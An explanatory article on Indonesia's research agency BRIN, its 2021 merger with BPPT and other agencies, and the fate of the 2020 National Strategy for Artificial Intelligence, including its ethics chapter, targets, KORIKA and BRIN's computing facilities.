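# Indonesia's National Research and Innovation Agency (BRIN) and the National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence (Stranas KA)

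## How BRIN absorbed BPPT and inherited the strategy

The National Research and Innovation Agency (Badan Riset dan Inovasi Nasional, BRIN) is the Indonesian government's research agency. It reports directly to the president and works on subjects ranging from public health and farming to nuclear energy and space. The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence (Strategi Nasional Kecerdasan Artifisial, or Stranas KA) is the country's plan for developing and using AI up to 2045. The Agency for the Assessment and Application of Technology (BPPT), which is older than BRIN, drafted the strategy and launched it on 10 August 2020. A year later BRIN absorbed BPPT, taking over its staff, property and duties.

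BPPT's engineers and researchers assessed technologies and helped put them to use, while a sister agency, the Indonesian Institute of Sciences (LIPI), covered science more broadly. The unit that took over from BPPT in 2021 largely kept its structure of sixteen centres. One covered information and communication technology, and the others' subjects included minerals, disaster risk, farm production, medicines, electronics, defence equipment, machinery and transport.

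### Two bodies with one name

Two different organisations have carried the name BRIN. The idea goes back to Law 11 of 2019, in which parliament called for a national research body, according to UIN Jakarta's *BRIN at a Crossroads*, an opinion article by the rector of a state Islamic university. President Joko Widodo set up the first BRIN that year through Presidential Regulation 74. A presidential regulation (Peraturan Presiden, or Perpres) is binding but cannot override a law passed by parliament.

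This first BRIN was joined to the research ministry, and the research minister, Bambang Brodjonegoro, was responsible for organising it. He missed two deadlines for settling its structure, the second in April 2020. The structure was still unsettled when BPPT, then a separate agency, launched Stranas KA.

The second BRIN dates from 28 April 2021. That day, Widodo dissolved the research ministry, moving higher education to the education ministry and research to BRIN, according to Burhani, Mulyani and Pamungkas (2021) in *The National Research and Innovation Agency (BRIN)*, a study from a Singapore research institute. He also appointed Laksana Tri Handoko, until then the head of LIPI, to lead the new agency.

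### The merger step by step

Widodo ordered the merger in Presidential Regulation 33 of 2021. *Presidential Regulation Merges 4 Institutions into BRIN* (Nurita, 2021) lists the four agencies as LIPI, BPPT, the nuclear energy agency BATAN and the space agency LAPAN. The report, in English translation, gives the government's deadline as "a minimum of two years". This is probably a slip, since InfoKomputer's *Jokowi Teken Perpres BRIN Empat Lembaga Penelitian Ini Dilebur* gives two years as the maximum, as a deadline normally would.

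Regulation 33 lasted about four months. Scientists and lawmakers objected that a presidential regulation could not set aside the laws Parliament had passed in 1997 and 2013 providing for nuclear and space agencies. On 24 August 2021 Widodo replaced it with Presiden Republik Indonesia's *Peraturan Presiden Nomor 78 Tahun 2021 tentang Badan Riset dan Inovasi Nasional* (2021). In the preamble he conceded that the earlier text had shortcomings and cited both laws as grounds for the new one, but the merger went ahead.

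Article 70 of Regulation 78 transferred the tasks, functions and authority of the four agencies to BRIN within one year. Article 71 did the same for their money, staff, equipment, assets and documents. The closing articles show that Regulation 33 had already revoked the decrees that gave the four agencies their legal basis, so BPPT had been without one since the spring. Its officials carried on under transitional rules until 1 September 2021, when "research organisations" inside BRIN replaced the four agencies.

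On 22 September Handoko signed BRIN's *Peraturan Badan Riset dan Inovasi Nasional Nomor 11 Tahun 2021* (2021), which established the research organisation for the assessment and application of technology. The organisation kept BPPT as its official short name for a while, but it was now a unit whose head reported to Handoko.

In January 2022 BRIN dropped that unit from its list of research organisations and divided its centres, along with those of another dissolved unit, among three new organisations: energy and manufacturing, nanotechnology and materials, and electronics and informatics. The change took effect inside the agency on 1 February. Handoko signed BRIN's *Peraturan Badan Riset dan Inovasi Nasional Nomor 7 Tahun 2022* (2022), which revoked the rule behind the BPPT unit, on 25 February, and it came into force on 1 March. BRIN's *Peraturan Badan Riset dan Inovasi Nasional Nomor 10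 Tahun 2022* (2022), which founded the electronics and informatics organisation, was signed and came into force on the same dates. One of that organisation's six centres works on AI and cyber security.

### Who became responsible for Stranas KA

Stranas KA does not appear in Regulation 78 or in the three BRIN regulations that first kept the BPPT unit and then broke it up. BRIN inherited the strategy only as part of everything it took over from BPPT. The head of BRIN is responsible for all of the agency's tasks, so Handoko was responsible for the strategy as well as for nuclear reactors, research ships and botanical gardens.

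The break-up in 2022 made the succession harder to trace. Formally, the rule for the energy and manufacturing organisation replaced the rule for the BPPT unit. That organisation's seven centres cover subjects such as transport, hydrodynamics and product testing, while AI went to the electronics and informatics organisation. The AI centre has the same standard functions as its neighbours, which are research, scientific recommendations, technical guidance, cooperation and monitoring within its field. Its staff can advise on AI policy, but in BRIN's Regulation 10 Handoko did not assign them to coordinate a strategy across ministries.

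The closest fit is higher up, with the deputy for research and innovation policy, whose office could take on at least the research parts of a national AI strategy. Under Articles 18 to 20 of Regulation 78, this deputy draws up the national science master plan and the research roadmaps, coordinates their programmes and budgets, and evaluates the results. BRIN does use its planning powers. ANTARA, the state news agency, describes a draft national research roadmap for 2026 to 2045, prepared by a team of 279 people, 230 of them experts from universities, government bodies and industry. The roadmap has the same end year as Stranas KA but covers research as a whole.

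### The head and the steering council

BRIN has two layers, an executive and a steering council. Under rules Widodo set in 2021, the president appoints and dismisses both the head and the council. Their terms last up to five years and can be renewed once. The head has the rank and pay of a minister, and reports to the president once a year and to the council at least every six months.

The council's chair comes ex officio from the steering council of the state agency for Pancasila, Indonesia's official ideology. That made Megawati Soekarnoputri the chair. Megawati, a former president who leads the Indonesian Democratic Party of Struggle (PDI-P), one of the country's main parties, had publicly proposed a national research agency in January 2019. The finance and planning ministers are her deputies, and up to seven professionals or academics fill the other seats. This mix was a concession, because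 under Regulation 33 all the members would have come from the Pancasila agency's council.

The chair can do more than advise. Article 7 allows her to give direction, evaluation, and "approval or policy recommendations", and in certain circumstances to form a special task force to make the executive's work more effective. Article 10 requires the head to pay heed to the council's direction. It does not explicitly require him to obey, but he has good reason to keep the chair's support because his policies may need her approval.

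Critics objected early to the involvement of political parties in research supervision. Burhani and colleagues counted it among the agency's major challenges, and they thought such problems of research culture more serious than budget, buildings or staff numbers. Asia News Network's *Indonesia’s research sector in disarray as new chief takes over* reports that the merger turned researchers into civil servants, which critics warned would open the way to political interference with Megawati as chief adviser. The government replied that civil-service status would improve researchers' welfare. That may well be true, but better pay and security do not address the critics' concern about independence.

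The objection has some support from a commentary reposted by APSN (2025), a regional solidarity network, which reports that some council members agreed to propose Handoko's immediate replacement to Widodo's successor, Prabowo Subianto. The plan failed, and the commentary cites reports that Megawati opposed it. These are second-hand reports in an opinion piece hostile to the agency's leadership. If they are right, a party leader had a large say in who ran the country's research, though the president held the formal power.

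### The disputes and the case for merging

Besides the four agencies, Article 65 of Regulation 78 also moved the ministries' research units into BRIN. *BRIN consolidates 919 research units in 74 ministries agencies* (The Indonesia, 2022) reports that by January 2022 the plan covered 919 units from 74 ministries and agencies. BRIN planned to regroup them into 104 research centres. Units from the environment and health ministries and the Attorney General's Office moved first, followed by those from fisheries, agriculture and energy. More than 11,000 employees had been transferring since September 2021 from the former research ministry and the four agencies alone.

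The best-known institute harmed by the merger into BRIN was the Eijkman Institute for Molecular Biology, which was about 130 years old and had sequenced the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19. Some of its researchers lost their posts because they were not on the government payroll, Asia News Network reports. The wording of Regulation 78 may explain why. Its clause on the ministries' research units transfers civil servants, equipment, funding and assets, but not contract researchers. A laboratory that relied on them could therefore move to BRIN with all its equipment but only some of its staff.

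Handoko justified the consolidation by pointing to waste and duplication. In 2018 the Corruption Eradication Commission examined Rp24.92 trillion of government research money and found that only 43.74 percent went to research and development. Much of the rest paid for operating costs, and the commission also reported overlapping and fictitious projects. Handoko called BRIN a "research mothership" that would house all the state's research, and in August 2021 the agency announced that it would close redundant institutes to save money. Handoko was right about the problems, but a single employer was not necessarily the only solution, since a common funding body with strict audits might also have caught fictitious projects.

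The best evidence for his side is in the agency's output. BRIN's *Peraturan Badan Riset dan Inovasi Nasional Nomor 3 Tahun 2026* (2026), the strategic plan for 2025 to 2029, contains these figures for the years after the merger:

| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Target for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles in international journals | 3,257 | 5,284 | 6,117 | 4,505 |
| Citations in international journals | 41,043 | 31,105 | 52,981 | 26,541 |
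| Research products in use by industry or the public | 62 | 258 | 303 | 175 |
| Domestic patent applications | 356 | 762 | 1,117 | 700 |
| Domestic patents granted | 133 | 181 | 287 | 300 |

Nearly all the figures rose, and the number of articles almost doubled in two years. But the series begins after the four agencies merged, so it has no earlier baseline. BRIN was also still taking in staff from the ministries during 2022, so some of the growth may be papers that these researchers would have published at their previous institutions. The targets are also a weak test, because BRIN adjusted the national indicators in 2023 to fit its own plan. About a fifth of the 2024 articles (1,182) appeared in top-quartile journals. Of the 36 firms in the start-up programme's 2023–2024 intake, 16 have stopped operating.

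The figures make it hard to argue that research at BRIN collapsed, but none of this settles whether the merger justified the hardship for the people who went through it.

### A new head, and the money

Prabowo replaced Handoko with Arif Satria on 10 November 2025 (Cabinet Secretariat, *President Prabowo Installs New BRIN Head, Deputy Head*, 2025), about five months before Handoko's five-year term would have ended. ANTARA reported that Arif was the rector of IPB, the agricultural university in Bogor. His deputy, the retired vice admiral Amarulla Octavian, stayed on from Handoko's term.

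Arif took office promising to address years of restructuring disputes and discontent among researchers, according to The Jakarta Post's *New BRIN chief promises consolidation* (2025). Critics told the newspaper that he would first have to restore confidence in a fragmented research system. The commentary that APSN reposted argues that a new head alone would solve little, and that BRIN needs restructuring and a return to its original purpose. Prabowo had amended Regulation 78 earlier in 2025, through Presidential Regulation 95, so the 2021 rules alone no longer govern the agency.

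Parliament has since become more supportive of the agency. In June 2026 its members praised Arif's efforts to tie research to industry's needs and backed a larger budget (CNN Indonesia, *DPR Apresiasi Kinerja BRIN, Dukung Penguatan Anggaran Riset-Inovasi*, 2026). Two weeks later the state secretary, Prasetyo Hadi, announced that Prabowo had raised the national research budget to Rp4 trillion (Mufarida, *Mensesneg*, 2026). Lalu Hadrian Irfani, a deputy chair of the parliamentary commission that deals with research, wanted more, and put the ideal budget for 2027 at Rp7–8 trillion (Liputan6, *DPR Minta Anggaran Riset Lebih dari Rp 4 Triliun*, 2026).

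Prasetyo was speaking of national research, so his Rp4 trillion is not necessarily BRIN's own budget. It is also not directly comparable with the Rp26 trillion a year that Burhani and colleagues gave in 2021 as the government's allocation for research. The two figures probably count different things, because a real fall from Rp26 trillion to Rp4 trillion would mean that the state had nearly given up on research. The older figure probably includes much of the overhead that the Corruption Eradication Commission had complained about.

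## What the 2020 strategy says and promises

BPPT drafted Stranas KA in about half a year. In February 2020 Michael Purwoadi, the agency's director of information and communication technology, said he hoped to finish in July, according to Tempo's *BPPT to Complete National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Two weeks later BPPT's head, Hammam Riza, described a six-month drafting period and a focus on government, which he thought badly needed AI to become more efficient. InfoKomputer's *Strategi Pemerintah Kembangkan Teknologi Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reported his remarks and gave July 2020 as the planned date for a presidential regulation on the strategy. The strategy's forewords date from July, and the launch followed on 10 August, according to the New Zealand Embassy in Jakarta's *Indonesias National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), but the presidential regulation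 was not issued with it.

### Drafting and launch

The finished book, BPPT's *Strategi Nasional Kecerdasan Artifisial Indonesia Tahun 2020-2045* (2020), lists 80 people in five working groups. An official from the research ministry chaired the group on ethics and policy, and an academic from the University of Indonesia chaired the one on talent. Purwoadi led the group on infrastructure and data. Indra Utoyo of the state bank BRI led the group on research and industrial innovation, and Yono Reksoprodjo of the Defence University led the group that chose the priorities and the first projects. Several companies had representatives in the groups, including the state telecoms firm Telkom, the online marketplace Bukalapak, the chatbot maker Kata.ai and Nodeflux, which makes software for analysing camera images.

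Handoko, who later became head of BRIN, had a smaller part. BPPT lists him as a representative of LIPI among nineteen people who, judging by the order of the headings, appear to be the team of reviewers. He was not in any of the working groups, though two of his LIPI colleagues were.

The 2020 strategy proposed KORIKA, a body for collaboration on AI between government, industry, universities and communities, under the name KORI-KA. GovInsider's *Indonesia unveils national AI roadmap* cannot be right to credit the strategy to KORIKA, which was only a proposal at the time.

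Iswara (2020) reported in *Indonesia sets sights on artificial intelligence in new national strategy* that outside experts welcomed the launch but wanted more. Wisnu Jatmiko, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Indonesia, asked for better internet connections and a national cloud computing system that would keep confidential information from leaking. Rudi Rusdiah, who chaired the Big Data and AI Association, wanted the government to put trade and industry first and to regulate against algorithmic errors that could harm people.

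Alia Yofira Karunian, a researcher at the policy institute ELSAM, asked for fairness, accountability and transparency, and for a right not to be subject to automated decisions. That went further than the strategy, whose ethics chapter mentions automated decision-making only as an example of what a specific rule might cover.

### Four focus areas and five priority fields

The four focus areas are ethics and policy, talent, infrastructure and data, and research and industrial innovation. They were chosen after a review that listed the country's strengths and weaknesses under headings from the World Economic Forum. BPPT reported that Indonesia had few AI specialists, few open datasets in its own language, no rules on AI ethics and no supervisory body. Government agencies ran more than 2,700 data centres and kept conflicting records on subjects such as poor families and farm output. Computing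 capacity for research was modest, with 880 processor cores across two BPPT units and 2,648 at LIPI.

Work in these areas was meant to serve five priority fields: health, bureaucratic reform, education and research, food security, and mobility and smart cities. BPPT proposed at least one early project for each.

The strategy's health project was a COVID-19 chatbot that would answer questions at any hour, screen people with the health ministry's questions and refer doubtful cases to medical staff. For bureaucratic reform, BPPT was already developing a face-recognition system that would let civil servants working from home record their attendance by phone. The software would check their location and confirm that the camera was pointed at a live person, not a photograph. Bureaucratic reform had the president's backing, since in November 2019 Widodo had ordered agencies to replace two tiers of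 civil servants with AI.

The education project was a test that adapts its questions to each pupil and sorts pupils by ability. An early version existed, but only for mathematics in a few primary schools. For food security, the agriculture ministry and the space agency LAPAN would predict rice harvests from satellite images. In cities, public cameras would detect people without masks in areas under pandemic restrictions.

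The OECD policy database's entry, *National AI Strategy* (2025), gives a different list of five focus areas for the strategy: AI, the internet of things, advanced robotics, augmented reality and 3D printing. According to Iswara, those were the research ministry's own technology priorities.

### The ethics chapter

The ethics chapter begins with the aim that AI should benefit humanity and earn the public's trust. BPPT sets six conditions for this, and the first is human oversight, which can take three forms:

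- **Human in the loop:** a person can intervene in every decision the system makes.
- **Human on the loop:** people can intervene while designing the system, and they monitor it once it runs.
- **Human in command:** people oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it.

An official in the loop would have to be able to step in each time a camera flagged someone without a mask, while an official on the loop would only have to watch how the system performed overall. BPPT did not specify which form of oversight a risky use needs, so a developer could choose the lightest and still claim to follow the strategy.

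The second condition is technical robustness, including a backup plan for when something goes wrong. The others are privacy and sound data management, decisions that people can understand and trace, benefit to society and the environment, and fairness without discrimination. The strategy covers accountability separately, in a passage that asks developers to be open with the government and the public about how they build their systems.

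BPPT bases all this on Pancasila, which it describes as a family-like outlook in which the people as a whole come first but each individual keeps their dignity. It adds the ten principles of Law 11 of 2019 on science and technology, which range from faith in God and scientific truth to respect for traditional knowledge and the sovereignty of the state. Few Indonesians would object to any of these principles, but BPPT does not explain what they would require of the uses it proposes, such as a program that scores farmers for credit.

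The chapter on data also emphasises the collective. One of its aims is for the state to be able to obtain all the data it needs for its strategic interests. BPPT wanted regulators in each sector to weigh this need against companies' interest in keeping their data secret. To protect ordinary people's privacy, it relied on anonymised or synthetic data and on a data protection law that parliament had not yet passed.

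According to the chapter, AI cannot be a legal subject with rights and duties because it is a product of human technology. The conclusion is sensible, since it leaves responsibility with people and organisations, and BPPT wanted rules on criminal and civil liability for unintended harm. But the reasoning is weak, because companies are also human creations, and the same passage counts organisations formed by people as legal subjects. A better argument would be that making a program liable achieves little if it owns nothing and cannot pay compensation.

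### The promises that can be checked

Much of the strategy consists of studies, guidelines and "strengthening", which are hard to hold anyone to. These eight promises from BPPT are more concrete:

| Promise | Purpose | Who was to act |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential regulation | Make the strategy legally binding | Research ministry and law ministry |
| Ethics commission | Steer AI policy and supervise codes of ethics | Research ministry, with BPPT's help |
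| Personal data protection law | Secure the data used to train AI | Communications ministry and parliament |
| Cybersecurity law | Protect AI systems and the networks they run on | National Cyber and Crypto Agency |
| Coordinating body (KORI-KA) | Direct joint research by government, industry, universities and communities | Research ministry, with four supporting institutions |
| Shared computing | Give developers sample data and computing power on one platform | Tourism and creative economy ministry |
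| Talent map | Match workers, researchers and entrepreneurs with industry's needs | Labour, research and tourism ministries |
| Tsunami prediction | Make warnings faster and more accurate | Weather agency BMKG, BPPT, LIPI and others |

The presidential regulation mattered most, because without it no ministry had a legal duty to carry out the rest. In March the plan was to issue it in July. BPPT moved it to the medium term in the finished strategy, reasoning that drafting a regulation could take more than a year.

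BPPT wanted the ethics commission to be the body responsible for AI, guiding national policy and keeping development in line with the strategy. But the commission that Law 11 provides for is temporary, and its job is to approve, supervise and if necessary punish conduct in research and the application of technology. It is hard to see how a temporary panel could have steered a policy for 25 years.

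BPPT proposed that it would audit AI technology itself until the commission existed. It had some legal basis for this, because a 2001 presidential decree gave it a role in monitoring and assessing technology. But it was also building AI systems for the government, so it would have had to audit its own work or find another auditor. BPPT was dissolved soon afterwards, which made the question moot.

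Choosing the tourism ministry to lead on shared computing is also odd, because elsewhere in the strategy BPPT gave the communications ministry the closely related jobs of bringing together data centre owners and setting standards for cloud computing.

### Quick wins

A "quick win" is a project meant to build early momentum and confidence in the strategy. BPPT set seven criteria:

1. It takes no more than a year.
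2. It is not too complex in its technology, permits, scope or coordination.
3. It carries little risk to information security, jobs or people, and is likely to succeed.
4. The staff, infrastructure, data and supporting technology are ready.
5. It has a fairly large economic effect and brings social benefits.
6. It is cheap, and public or private money can pay for it.
7. The government or a company is already working on it, alone or with others.

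BPPT then described eleven projects, some of which fit the criteria poorly. One was the data protection law. The bill was already before parliament, so it met the last criterion, but neither BPPT nor the communications ministry could decide when parliament would vote. BPPT had just put the presidential regulation in the medium term for fear that it would take more than a year, even though a regulation needs no parliamentary vote.

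Tsunami prediction fits the list even less well. Indonesia already had a system that sent out earthquake information automatically, while geophysicists refined the estimates as more seismic data arrived. BPPT wanted to combine old and new sensor readings with the experts' annotations and train a model on them. The model would learn either from chosen features, such as the shape of the seismic waves and the height of the sea, or directly from the data through deep learning. Engineers could then combine its predictions with those of a conventional geophysical model. This is a reasonable research plan, but it was neither simple nor low in risk, because it involved six government agencies as well as universities and companies, and a missed tsunami can kill thousands of people.

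The seventh criterion favoured projects the participants were already building. The list included BPPT's chatbot platform for government and its attendance system. It also included a camera system for detecting masks and a COVID-19 chatbot, which BPPT assigned to "industry" without naming a firm. The group that chose the projects included two people from Nodeflux and one from Kata.ai. These companies were therefore helping to choose projects in their own line of business, though it makes sense to ask companies what they can deliver within a year.

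KORI-KA, the body meant to coordinate the research, is not among the eleven. In the research chapter, BPPT calls KORI-KA essential and wants it set up as a quick win.

### The roadmap

The roadmap has three tables. One covers the focus areas from 2020 to 2024 in seventeen pages, another covers them from 2025 to 2045 in seven, and the third covers the priority fields, but only up to 2024.

For 2020 to 2024, BPPT planned 83 programmes in the focus areas: 9 in ethics and policy, 19 in talent, 17 in infrastructure and data, and 38 in research and industrial innovation. The programme table lists the institutions responsible for each programme and has a column for each year, but it has no budget column. BPPT hoped to fund the programmes from the state budget by matching them to the government's five-year development plan. Each programme therefore depended on whether the ministry in charge requested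 funds.

It also made the strategy vulnerable to reorganisation. Five of the nine ethics and policy programmes, including those for the presidential regulation, the ethics commission and the coordinating body, named BPPT or the research ministry. Widodo had dissolved both institutions within about a year of the launch.

### The headline targets

The strategy's best-known numbers are in its section on research and innovation. BPPT expected AI to raise Indonesia's gross domestic product (GDP) by 10.5 percent by 2030 and by 22.5 percent by 2045. It also expected the country to be among the world's top ten in mastery of AI by 2030, and in the top five in farming and fisheries.

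BPPT cites no source for the GDP figures where it sets them, and gives no base year or method. Numbers this precise probably come from an economic forecast, but readers cannot tell whose. Their meaning is also uncertain, but the likeliest reading is that GDP in 2030 would be 10.5 percent higher than it would have been without AI, or about one percentage point of extra growth a year over ten years. Reaching 22.5 percent in 2045 would then require only about 0.7 points a year. The boost would therefore weaken after 2030, just as AI was supposed to be spreading through the economy, and BPPT does not explain why.

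The national accounts will show GDP in 2030, but not how much of it is due to AI. To estimate that, statisticians would need a model of what GDP would have been without AI. BPPT planned to measure the effect of AI research on GDP at regular intervals but did not decide how, and two economists with different models could reach opposite conclusions about the same year.

A simpler flaw in the top-ten target is that BPPT did not choose a ranking. Rankings based on research papers, patents, investment or government readiness would differ, so Indonesia could meet the target on one and miss it on another.

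### The strategy by its own standard

In the strategy's opening chapter, BPPT cites a study by the Konrad Adenauer Stiftung, a German political foundation, of the AI strategies of the United States, China, Britain, France, Finland and South Korea. The study found that these strategies defined AI unclearly, set goals too vague to measure, gave too little attention to domestic computing power, and neglected the wider ecosystem. BPPT promised that its own strategy would have a clear definition of AI and measurable goals.

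The strategy does not give a workable definition of AI. Its chapters on the focus areas and priority fields describe AI as a product of human technology and as part of computing and cognitive science, which would hardly help a regulator decide which software a rule covers.

Some of the strategy's goals are easier to measure than others. It is easy to check whether a law has passed, and the GDP targets include numbers. But the main indicator for infrastructure and data is the "number and quality" of all the people and things mentioned in its goals. The talent chapter does not say how many specialists the country should train. Its only headcount, given in a diagram, is 100 recruits for a proposed joint venture between government and industry.

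BPPT did better on computing. It counted the machines that universities and research agencies already had, and proposed linking them and building a national AI supercomputer centre in stages. It did not give the centre's size or cost.

The strategy also planned many institutions for the AI ecosystem, perhaps too many. Besides KORI-KA and the ethics commission, BPPT proposed a data ethics council, a national council for data and AI ethics, an AI council and a consortium for talent, and it referred to an office that would manage AI nationally. Some of these may be the same body under different names. The AI council has two distinct jobs, settling disputes between data producers and users and advising the government on AI in general.

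Singapore, which BPPT considered the most advanced country in the region, had a simpler design. By BPPT's own account, Singapore's National AI Office coordinated everyone's efforts. Its programmes were also narrower. One, called 100 Experiments, funded AI solutions to problems that companies had identified, and another trained new specialists in nine months. Singapore is a small, wealthy city-state, and Indonesia could not have copied all of this across more than 500 cities and districts. But it could have put one office in charge, and a nine-month course would have cost little to try.

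## AI research, computing and language models since 2021

KORIKA, the collaboration body that BPPT had called essential to AI research, was founded on 10 August 2021, a year to the day after the launch of Stranas KA. The research ministry, which was supposed to set it up, no longer existed by then, and BPPT ceased to exist three weeks later. KORIKA became an association (*perkumpulan*), according to its chairman's foreword to *Prosiding Use Cases Artificial Intelligence Indonesia* (Trilaksono, Riza and colleagues, 2023), a collection of Indonesian AI projects published by BRIN's press.

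### KORIKA

KORIKA involved many of the same people. Hammam Riza, who had headed BPPT since 2019, became its chairman. OpenGov Asia traces the association to an AI innovation centre that grew out of the strategy. Its founder, Bambang Brodjonegoro, was the research minister who had struggled to organise the first BRIN. By 2024 he chaired KORIKA's supervisory board and was president commissioner of Telkom, according to InfoKomputer's *KORIKA Gelar Ajang AIIS 2024 Percepat Pertumbuhan AI di Indonesia* (2024).

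In GovInsider's *How Indonesia's new national strategy aims to accelerate the growth*, Hammam explained that any person, company or public body can join KORIKA, which he described as a bridge between its members. The strategy had set out a larger role for KORI-KA, which was to direct joint research. As an association, KORIKA can connect ministries with companies but has no authority over them.

As an association, KORIKA has no automatic claim on the state budget. It had a sponsorship committee for its 2021 summit, and companies are partners in several of its later projects. Hammam complained in VOI's *Chairman Of Korika Prof. Hammam Riza Reveals AI Market In Indonesia Promises* that it was still unclear how much the government would spend on the digital projects in the strategy.

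KORIKA and BRIN have offices at the same street address in central Jakarta, and they organised the November 2021 summit together. BRIN staff held four of the seven seats on the summit's main committee and all six on its virtual exhibition committee. ANTARA reported that the organisers expected 20,000 people and 100 virtual booths.

The 2023 book came out of that summit. It opens with BRIBRAIN, a central AI system that the state bank BRI uses for customer contact, lending decisions, fraud detection and daily operations. Its developers write that many banks struggle to extend AI beyond a few uses because their core software is old and hard to change and their data are not ready. Other chapters cover a robot that serves COVID-19 patients, a system for monitoring broiler chickens and a self-driving tram. The book is a useful catalogue of projects that KORIKA collected, but KORIKA did not build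 most of them.

In November 2023 the communications ministry asked KORIKA to revise Stranas KA, a 25-year plan. Nezar Patria, the deputy minister, said the text predated generative AI and needed updating before it became a presidential regulation. On 30 November, Hammam said he hoped to finish before the election on 14 February 2024, eleven weeks later, according to VOI's *CORIKA Targets Revision Of Artificial Intelligence Stranas Can Be Completed Before Election*. The ministry later drew up its own AI roadmap.

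KORIKA has announced many other partnerships. In 2023 Hammam said it would work with OpenAI on a system suited to Indonesian values, with people involved at each stage of development, ANTARA reported. In September 2025 KORIKA launched a different product, Korika Chat. It was made with the company Datasaur, uses open-source technology, and searches documents for state firms, public institutions and small businesses, according to VOI's *Korika Launches Korika Chat, Local GenAI Plantform For Access To Public Information* (2025). KORIKA is also working with the health ministry, the weather agency BMKG and others on early warnings for malaria and other climate-sensitive diseases, according to VOI's *CORIKA And AREA31 Develop AI Innovation To Overcome Health Impacts*.

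### BRIN's own AI research

The New Zealand Embassy in Jakarta noted in 2023 that BRIN had continued to refer to Stranas KA in its planning after the merger. BRIN's main unit for AI is the Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and Cyber Security. In August 2025 Hilman Pardede, a research professor at the centre, met PT BISA Artifisial Indonesia, an Indonesian company, and STRIDE, a Malaysian defence research institute. He told them the centre had completed several studies and wanted partners to put the results to use, according to RRI's *BRIN Initiates Collaboration with Malaysia in AI Research* (2025).

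Other parts of BRIN also study or use AI. Its education researchers surveyed 922 teachers from various regions and found that they readily used AI to look for teaching methods and prepare materials quickly. According to VOI, researcher Suarman Halawa said the teachers knew a good deal about the tools, but the study also found them less aware of the risks. The findings are useful for writing guidance, though they do not show whether pupils learn more. The work also falls short of what BPPT had promised for education, a working test that adapts to each pupil.

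The strategy included a plan to predict rice harvests from satellite images. In December 2025, more than five years after the strategy was released, BRIN's head, Arif Satria, asked for faster use of AI in processing such images for farming and disaster management, according to RRI's *BRIN Pushes AI Innovation to Deliver Faster, Precise Data for Society* (2025). BRIN plans to launch its own imaging satellite, NEO-1, in early 2027.

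The tsunami prediction system was probably not ready by the time of KORIKA's book. The chapters on disasters include one on reducing flood damage, which Hammam co-wrote, and another on detecting water levels in camera images, but none is about tsunami prediction. A working system would have been an obvious inclusion because the strategy listed it as a quick win. ANTARA's account of Arif's presentation to President Prabowo in August 2026 does not mention one either. This evidence is indirect, and researchers may well have built prototypes, but those would not have given the public the faster warnings that BPPT promised.

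### Grants for outside researchers

BRIN also funds research at other institutions through its Research and Innovation for Advanced Indonesia (RIIM) scheme. It runs some of the scheme's calls jointly with foreign agencies. For example, JST and BRIN (2024) offered to fund up to five Indonesian-Japanese projects. In another call with Japan, JSPS and BRIN (2025) accepted Indonesian citizens from BRIN, universities, industry and community organisations, provided that their institutions were legally registered.

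The rules on spending are less generous. Under BRIN's *RIIM Kolaborasi Internasional e-Asia 14th Call for Proposal*, a grant can pay field workers, but not the lead researcher, team members or administrators. It also covers domestic travel for the research. People outside BRIN can apply to its separate mobility scheme only if they work with one of its research groups. These terms suit a salaried professor who needs to collect soil samples, but they fit AI research poorly because engineers' time is often among its largest costs.

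### Computing

BPPT's strategy gave the tourism ministry the job of offering developers shared computing. BRIN now provides much of what researchers can use, through three systems:

| System | Hardware | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Mahameru 4 | 92 nodes, each with 64 processor cores and 256 GB of memory | Researchers, students and the public, for non-commercial research |
| GPU cluster | One Nvidia DGX node | BRIN researchers and their partners |
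| ASEAN-Korea facility | 64 Nvidia H200 GPUs and 28 FuriosaAI chips | Citizens of ASEAN states, including those in industry and government |

BRIN's Mahameru 4 computing cluster has 5,888 cores. In 2020, BPPT counted 3,528 cores across its own units and LIPI. Mahameru 4 is free to use. Accounts last 90 days for students, 180 days for lecturers and a year for BRIN researchers. Only BRIN researchers can run a job on several nodes or for more than three days. Foreign academics need a link to BRIN or an Indonesian university.

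The GPUs, which do most of the computation in AI training, are harder to access. Mahameru's operating rules open the DGX cluster to academics and the general public, while BRIN's *Layanan HPC untuk GPU Cluster* limits free use to its researchers and their collaborators. BRIN may have inherited the node from BPPT. InfoKomputer's *BPPT Adopsi Artificial Intelligence Perkuat Teknologi Modifikasi Cuaca* reports that BPPT had a DGX A100 before the merger, and BRIN's description of the cluster lists that model as one of two possibilities.

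The third system is much more powerful, and South Korea paid for most of it. It opened on 18 June 2026 as part of a four-year, $10 million project that also includes a science information service and training for 160 specialists, according to KISTI (2026), the Korean institute that developed the system with BRIN. The money comes from a fund for cooperation between Korea and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. BRIN provided space, electricity and an internet connection, according to ASEAN's *Building High Performance Computing (HPC) Infrastructure and HPC Capacity*.

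Indonesian researchers have to share the ASEAN-Korea high-performance computing (HPC) facility with the rest of the region. In *ASEAN-Korea HPC Facility in Indonesia (AKF)*, BRIN asks applicants for a proposal in AI or its scientific uses, and each call can set its own limit on the computing resources a project may use. BRIN held an information session for prospective users in September 2026.

The machine reached 3.1 petaflops in testing, or 3.1 million billion operations a second. TOP500's *ASEAN-Korea HPC Facility in Indonesia* (2026) ranked it 435th in the world in June and 462nd in November. At that rate, it will soon fall out of the top 500.

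Digital Today, a Korean news site, reported that the facility could train large-scale AI models. That depends on what "large" means. The 3.1 petaflops refer to high-precision arithmetic, while language models train at lower precision, where 64 H200s have a theoretical speed of about 63 petaflops. In practice, 40 percent of that would be a fair result. Training takes roughly six operations for each of the model's parameters and each token (a piece of a word) in its training text. The whole machine would then need:

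- about a day to adapt an existing model of 8 billion parameters with 50 billion tokens of Indonesian text
- about three weeks to train such a model from nothing on a trillion tokens
- about eleven months to do so on 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024
- more than twelve years to perform 10^25 operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk

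BRIN could use this machine to adapt a good open model to Indonesian. That is probably a better use of it than trying to train a leading model, which would not be possible even if BRIN were the only user.

### Shared data

AI developers also need data, and BPPT was counting on government agencies to share theirs. President Widodo had ordered them to do so in a 2019 regulation on Satu Data ("One Data"), which set common standards so that officials could combine records from different agencies. In March 2023 Laksana Tri Handoko, then head of BRIN, told Kompas in the article *Strengthening HR in AI Era* that the country still had not gathered all its data systematically.

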